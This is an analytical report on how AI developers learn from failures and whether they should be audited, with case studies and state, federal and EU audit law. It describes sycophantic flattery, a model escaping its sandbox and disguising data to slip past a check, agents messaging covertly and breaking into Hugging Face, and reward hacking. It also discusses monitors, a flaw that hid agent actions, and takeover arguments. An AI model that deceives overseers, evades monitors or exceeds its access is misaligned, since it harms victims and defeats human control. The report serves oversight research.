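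Brundage is right about the history. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, had outsiders study each stage and said what might make it stop the release. The absence of misuse shows the danger was small, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and OpenAI found out through the staged release. Brundage's other complaint is about the burden of proof, which the Wingspread group put on the developer and Max More put on anyone who wanted restrictions. OpenAI did not openly adopt More's position in its statement, and elsewhere it recommended acting before risks fully materialise. But a company that looks back on a minor precaution as a mistake will probably be slower to take another.

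### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some asked it for advice about their health or relationships.

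OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement when tested separately. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more flattering and weakened another reward that had limited flattery.

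The automated tests looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, as a web company would with a canary group, and they seemed to like it. The only warning came from the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

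By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. This was much slower than CrowdStrike's 78 minutes, even though OpenAI controlled the servers. A crashed computer is obvious at once, but sycophancy looks like a success if the company measures whether people like the answers. Facebook had the same problem in Myanmar with its measures of sharing. A rollback also can't undo a decision that somebody made because the model encouraged it.

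OpenAI could have looked for this failure in advance. Its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Boeing had likewise failed to check MCAS against its own requirements.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It promised to do so even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and user ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to act on testers' judgement is probably the most useful change, because it covers faults that nobody has written a test for.

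### The model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and was letting some of its staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it was instructed to post the results of an experiment only to an internal chat channel, but the public contest it was working on called for results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a model can affect, and published the results on the public website. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but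 other contestants had already seen the method and built on it, so OpenAI could not reverse the harm, though it was trivial.

In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was sending so the check would not recognise it. OpenAI's safeguards examined one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of actions if each one looked acceptable.

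OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has reviewed it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasions.

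OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. That conclusion is reasonable for a release to a few employees under close observation. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI designed them around known failures and then tested them on those same failures. Those tests show little about how well the safeguards would detect new ones. One failure that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

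### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators connected its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI had been running cybersecurity evaluations to find out what several models could do and which safeguards they would need. One evaluation, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks in which an agent had to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were supposed to be working separately in sandboxes found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93 percent were among the 198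 unsolved ones.

Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They continued, and attacked a real company, because a published description of the evaluation included a check on how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not have this check.

They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to customers of other companies and into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

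The company had missed several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and the staff on duty decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts an internal service out of action, and the security team begins repairs |
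| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and the agents find new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, investigates, and finds that its agents were responsible |

The July repair resembles AECL's repairs to the Therac-25. OpenAI's security team closed the route it knew about, and the agents found another on the day the rebuilt service was ready. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May.

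OpenAI also ran these evaluations without many of the protections it gives its customers. When it later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The original runs also lacked the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring.

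The problem had deeper causes in training. Some agents had been rewarded for solving tasks by breaking the rules, which OpenAI thinks may have encouraged similar behaviour later. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has been unusually open about its mistakes but also chose what outsiders could examine. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how the company was run.

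### Harm before release

The main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring evidence of safety before public release would not have applied to it.

The other industries in this report usually keep their tests away from people who have not agreed to take part, or put someone in charge of stopping the test. For example, engineers break brackets in a laboratory, and a trained safety driver sits in an experimental car. When companies test on people, regulators have had to step in earlier. After thalidomide, for instance, the 1962 law tightened the rules on drug trials as well as on sales.

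OpenAI's defence of iteration had assumed that limited, monitored use would come before wider release. Its evaluations were meant to be limited, but the agents could break out of their sandbox, and nobody was monitoring them closely. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

### Pauses and repairs

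OpenAI first stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

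OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which advanced models use tools. If staff receive a top-priority alarm and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it covers, so a competitor that skips monitoring can move faster.

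These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

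On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, reported several further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its products' safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, of which the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious case.

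OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

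The pauses worked somewhat like Google's error budget, except that Google sets the permitted amount of failure in advance, while OpenAI decided after each incident whether to stop, for how long, and what would be enough to start again.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more systematic rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said such rigour would be hard to achieve for AI because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

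The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents should cover. The developer should clean its training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and check whether models recognise that they are being tested. Before relying on its sandboxes, it should have its own models attack them. If nobody answers a serious alarm in time, the training run should pause automatically.

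Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the training would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

The guidelines partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, because they apply to training, where the harm in July began. However, they don't cover release or use by employees. Giving several reviewers a veto is also better than giving it to one, since any reviewer who is worried can stop the work. In 2016, nobody at Boeing with doubts about MCAS had that power. But the reviewers OpenAI proposed are all its own managers, and a delay costs their employer money.

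OpenAI has also asked for outside rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements for the few companies that build the most capable models. Lehane also endorsed California bills on independent assessment and AI auditors.

By 1 December OpenAI's leaders had gone further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that under the proposal a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each agreed level. For the first level, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model does.

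OpenAI favours defining the levels by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to fake by training a model for a particular test. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

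### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI employees, took a different approach in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have specified protections against theft and misuse in place, or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that early policies of this kind set conditions for halting both development and release if safeguards were inadequate. These policies usually called for evaluations during training as well as before and after release.

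Under such a policy, a developer can keep iterating and learning from each model, but it decides in advance which result will make it stop. Iteration alone does not set that stopping point. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* supports iterative deployment for present models on the same condition, that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it no longer promises to pause whenever it lacks adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead. But it also means that the promise does not apply in a close race, when companies have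 the most reason to cut corners. An if-then rule that depends on what competitors do is also much harder for outsiders to check.

The two companies' actions later in the year did not closely follow their promises. OpenAI paused twice, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic described the delay as independent of any safety incident. Voluntary pauses therefore continued after a formal pledge ended, but each company decided when to pause and for how long. OpenAI complained that it had to make these decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

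### When one failure is final

All these repairs followed failures that people could recover from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that fixing problems after they happen cannot work for disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so people have to foresee such dangers and act before they occur.

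Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI models rather than designing them piece by piece, so they don't know exactly what goals a model has acquired. They can study its behaviour while it is too weak to overpower people, but the danger depends on how it behaves once it is strong enough to do so. If they had misjudged the first model to become that strong, they could not try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

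Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it control over important ones. Much as Wildavsky did, they recommend resilience, which includes many independent defences, good monitoring and the ability to recover. They also warn that restricting AI to a few approved companies would create single points of failure.

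The two sides disagree partly about whether the risk of an irreversible disaster rises or falls as developers gain experience. A good record does not settle this disagreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer builds six generations of models, and the first has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster.

| Risk in each new generation | Risk in the sixth | Chance of getting through the first five | Chance of a disaster within six |
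|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the last | 0.03% | 98% | 2% |
| The same | 1% | 95% | 6% |
| Twice that of the last | 32% | 72% | 51% |

Five generations without a disaster would be likely under both the first row and the last, so an observer could not easily use that record to tell them apart. Yet the next model would carry a risk of about 1 in 3,000 under one and 1 in 3 under the other. Evidence about which row is right has to come from smaller failures and from understanding why they happened.

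Iteration therefore depends on small failures coming first and resembling the large ones. OpenAI supports this assumption by claiming that progress is continuous, but a steady rise in ability can still suddenly change what a model can do to other people. The long-running model was more persistent than its predecessors, and that was enough for it to get past restrictions that had held until then. Mowshowitz fears that safety methods may stop working at about the same time as failures become much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that the next few years would likely bring jumps in capability at least as large as those so far, and called for "extreme caution".

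The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that it was a small failure that exposed a larger danger, that the damage was limited, and that another company's defences worked. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the attack counts against their expectation that AI systems will gain power only as people come to trust them. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers without permission, during a test meant to determine how far OpenAI could trust them.

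Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a stronger premise than the attack supports. The agents interfered with each other's work, some refused to take part, and OpenAI could still shut them down. A failure would be final only if the system resisted shutdown and could defeat every defence that people and other AI systems could put up. Whether a future model could do this is the central factual dispute, and nobody can safely settle it by experiment. A developer who assigns this even a modest probability has good reason to demand evidence before training such a model, because a staged release cannot contain a failure of that kind.

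The iterate-and-fix approach also assumes that somebody acts on the warnings. Bostrom's argument would apply to fewer cases if developers reliably stopped at the first sign of trouble. An OpenAI team saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack, and on 27 June the staff on duty looked at another sign and let the evaluation continue. The company wrote clearer rules only afterwards, covering when to raise a concern, who must respond, and who has the authority to stop a run.

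## Whether AI developers should be audited

OpenAI decided which week of the Hugging Face attack outside investigators could study. An Illinois law will take some of that control away from *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. From 2028, the largest of them must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois was the first American state to require this, although the auditors will mostly check whether companies follow their own rules.

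### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Both parties supported it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

The act covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. A developer has to hire an auditor only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. This requirement applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

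The act is about *catastrophic risk*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
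- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also excludes harm that builds up slowly. For example, it would not cover a chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to 10,000 people in separate conversations, because no single incident would hurt more than 50 people and bad advice is not on the list.

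Developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it prevents theft, and how it handles risks from its own use of the model. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements and describes any important departures. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

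An auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. It must provide any material the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that state officials also receive a redacted copy.

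Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for the companies involved. If a developer saved $20 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised, and the auditor had a 50% chance of noticing, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $500,000. The audit will therefore have to influence developers mainly through publicity and lawsuits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns clients that audit findings may become evidence against them in court.

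### A standard the company writes itself

The act specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. Suppose two companies use the same 100 tasks to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The more cautious company promises strong safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 tasks, while its rival promises them only at 80. Both then release models that complete 50 tasks, without the safeguards. An auditor should report a violation only at the more cautious company, although the two models are equally dangerous.

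The act may even encourage weak promises. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its commitments few and vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If, while the audit rule was in force, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, the next auditor would have had to judge it against the weaker version.

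Developers still may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so frameworks could become stricter as those standards develop. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reasonable argument for starting this way in its account of the thinking behind California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Illinois largely copied. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California therefore let companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management, and required them to disclose evidence that could help legislators write better rules later.

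People who call for AI audits may want an outsider to make any of three quite different decisions.

| Decision | What the outsider compares | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer keep its promises? | Its conduct with its own published framework | The auditor reports a violation, and the state may fine the company |
| Are the promises good enough? | The framework with an outside standard of acceptable risk | The company has to strengthen the framework |
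| May the developer go ahead? | Evidence about a particular model with an outside standard | The company may not train or release the model |

Illinois requires only a check on whether a company keeps its promises. This can expose a company that skips its own tests, but Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules, and two of the planes still crashed. To judge whether the promises are good enough, someone outside the company has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An approval system also needs an authority that can refuse permission before the developer acts.

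### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Under AB 1405, auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must register with the state by January 2029. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the limitations of each audit.

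The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher grade, the *independent verification organisation*, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to be audited. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

Legislators had considered giving audits more weight. Under one draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because a company could have bought legal protection from a certifier it had chosen, and its victims would have had to overcome it. A California State Assembly analysis describes another version, which covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well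 as audits of compliance with state law. The final law defines only compliance audits, so it too leaves open whether a developer's promises are good enough.

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether developers should have auditors stationed in their laboratories. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order did not require this.

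TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the experts also had to consider redefining reportable incidents to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. Illinois has the same gap, because its act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

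The experts reported on 18 November and went much further than the September laws. They recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposals, state officials could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Legislators could not introduce bills based on these recommendations until they returned on 7 December.

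### Washington and Brussels

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins report that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

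The accord does not replace the Illinois audit. A developer may follow federal rules instead of the Illinois act only if those rules include independent audits and Illinois officials find them at least roughly as strict as the act.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside experts evaluate these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators. These experts test the model but do not audit whether the company keeps its promises.

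| Rules as of December 2026 | Outside check | Who must have it | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly audit from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California's September laws | Audit by a registered auditor | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | External auditor | Companies that choose to sign | None |
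| EU code of practice | Evaluation by outside experts | Companies that choose to sign, with exceptions | None under the code, but up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if higher) for breaking the AI Act |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

### A fuller kind of audit

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, and 47 co-authors propose a much more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). Auditors would verify a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry, and so would help decide whether its promises are good enough.

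They would have auditors examine the whole company, because a test of one model can miss dangers from how people use it. For example, a model evaluation could not have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let work continue after an alarm. Auditors would look at computing hardware, security and management decisions as well as models, including those the company uses only internally. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Illinois leaves out most of the social harms.

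Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the developer and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

A developer might claim that its monitors read everything its agents do during training. At level 1, an auditor might study the company's description of the monitors and watch a demonstration. At level 2, she might also interview the staff who respond to alarms and compare the monitors' records with a list of training runs. At level 4, she would have to show that the company had not left any runs off the list, perhaps by independently measuring what its chips were doing.

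Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start at level 1, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading ones aim to reach level 2 early. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A developer determined to deceive its auditors could therefore still succeed under the best audit now available.

Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For instance, if an auditor had approved safeguards for a model without internet access, the approval would end when the company gave the model access. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that change daily.

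Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and could gain business from compulsory audits. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but they may be optimistic about how quickly a good auditing profession can grow. They acknowledge that audits could turn into box-ticking, and they want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States set up for company auditors after the Enron scandal.

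### What audits could achieve

The strongest reason for audits is that outsiders, such as insurers and businesses that use a developer's model, can't check most of what the developer says about safety. Developers have good reasons not to publish the details of their security or of dangerous experiments. An auditor can examine these details in confidence and report whether the developer's public claims are true.

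Insiders also miss problems. AECL repeatedly assured hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have injured their patients, and Boeing's engineers approved MCAS despite a failed simulator test. The trial review by METR and Redwood found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, which is direct evidence that outside reviewers can find serious faults at an AI developer. However, this was only one review, and OpenAI had agreed to it. Nobody has yet shown that audited AI companies cause less harm.

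Audits might also help rival developers trust each other. OpenAI complained that it had to decide on pauses without knowing what other developers were doing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, partly so the evaluators could verify a slowdown.

A simple model shows when auditing one AI company could lead another to keep its safeguards. Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both keep their safeguards, at 0 if it alone keeps them, and at 6 if it drops its own, whatever the rival does. If the company thinks the rival will keep its safeguards with probability p, it expects 10p from keeping its own and 6 from dropping them, so it will keep them only if p is above 0.6. A credible audit of the rival can raise p above that threshold.

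However, the company may gain more by cheating an honest rival. If dropping its safeguards while the rival kept them were worth 12, it would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the rival completely. To deter it, an audit would have to lead to a penalty worth more than 2, so the size of the fines matters.

### No agreed standard

Critics say that auditors have no settled standard to audit against, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that none exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that it is not even clear what auditors need to see. Chiodo thinks that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

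Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide how they gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest. These standards don't cover how much help with a biological weapon is too much. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without settling that question, so the lack of a standard for it is a weak objection to the Illinois audit. It is a much stronger objection to audits that would judge whether a framework is good enough.

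Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors and regulators can improve standards as they learn from experience. Aviation regulators did something similar with their one-in-a-billion limit, but they could start from a record of severe accidents. AI companies have no comparable record for their worst dangers, so the first standards will have to rest more on judgement. A sensible start would be to require specific precautions whose value is fairly clear, such as monitoring agents during training, without claiming to know the overall risk.

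### Models that change after the audit

An annual report may describe a system that no longer exists. Suppose that a developer makes one important change to its models or safeguards each month, and that each change has a 5 percent chance of making a particular finding untrue. After a year, the chance that the finding is out of date is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Setting an expiry date for audit findings would partly solve this problem, because customers would at least know when to stop relying on them. The Illinois act does not require one. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they substantially change a model, but they write that report themselves. A yearly audit can still give useful information about things that change slowly, such as whether a safety manager has the authority to stop a training run.

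A model may also behave differently when the user appears to be from an AI company. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that models answered more cautiously when told that the user worked at an AI laboratory. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, and that the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when the model doesn't appear to detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of ordinary use would not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could use both methods, but they should also check safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as whether its computer can reach the internet.

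### Too few auditors

Latham & Watkins expect few organisations to qualify for the Illinois audits at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Many of the people who could fill these roles work for the developers, so strict rules on independence make the shortage worse.

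Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement gives people a reason to train for the work. But legislators could make the shortage look smaller by accepting underqualified auditors. The exception in the European code at least makes a company admit that it could not find anyone suitable. If Illinois has too few auditors in 2028, it would do better to limit the first audits to the most serious dangers than to accept superficial reports on all ten subjects.

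### False reassurance

A bad audit could be worse than none if it makes people less careful. The more often auditors find the problems that exist, the more a clean report should reassure people.

Suppose that one developer in five has a serious gap in its safeguards. If auditors always pass sound companies and find 60 percent of the gaps, the chance that a company with a clean report has a gap is:

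(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If a developer has a 20 percent chance of having a serious safety gap, and auditors find only 10 percent of such gaps, a clean report lowers that chance only to about 18 percent. A customer who treats clean reports from strong and weak audits alike as proof of safety will make a serious mistake with the weak ones. Nobody knows what share of gaps AI audits find, but a state could estimate it by having a second team repeat part of an audit.

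The assurance levels would help readers tell a superficial audit from a thorough one if companies had to print the level on the first page. Redactions make this harder, because a developer may remove the details that show how little the auditor saw. Amodei said Anthropic would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redaction decisions would still be political and commercial. Under the Illinois act, the developer decides what to redact, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Giving state officials the unredacted report would be a better safeguard.

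### The cost to smaller companies

Large firms can often afford regulation more easily than smaller competitors. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 1 percent of annual revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.025 percent at one that brings in $20 billion. Strict rules could therefore protect the leading developers from competition.

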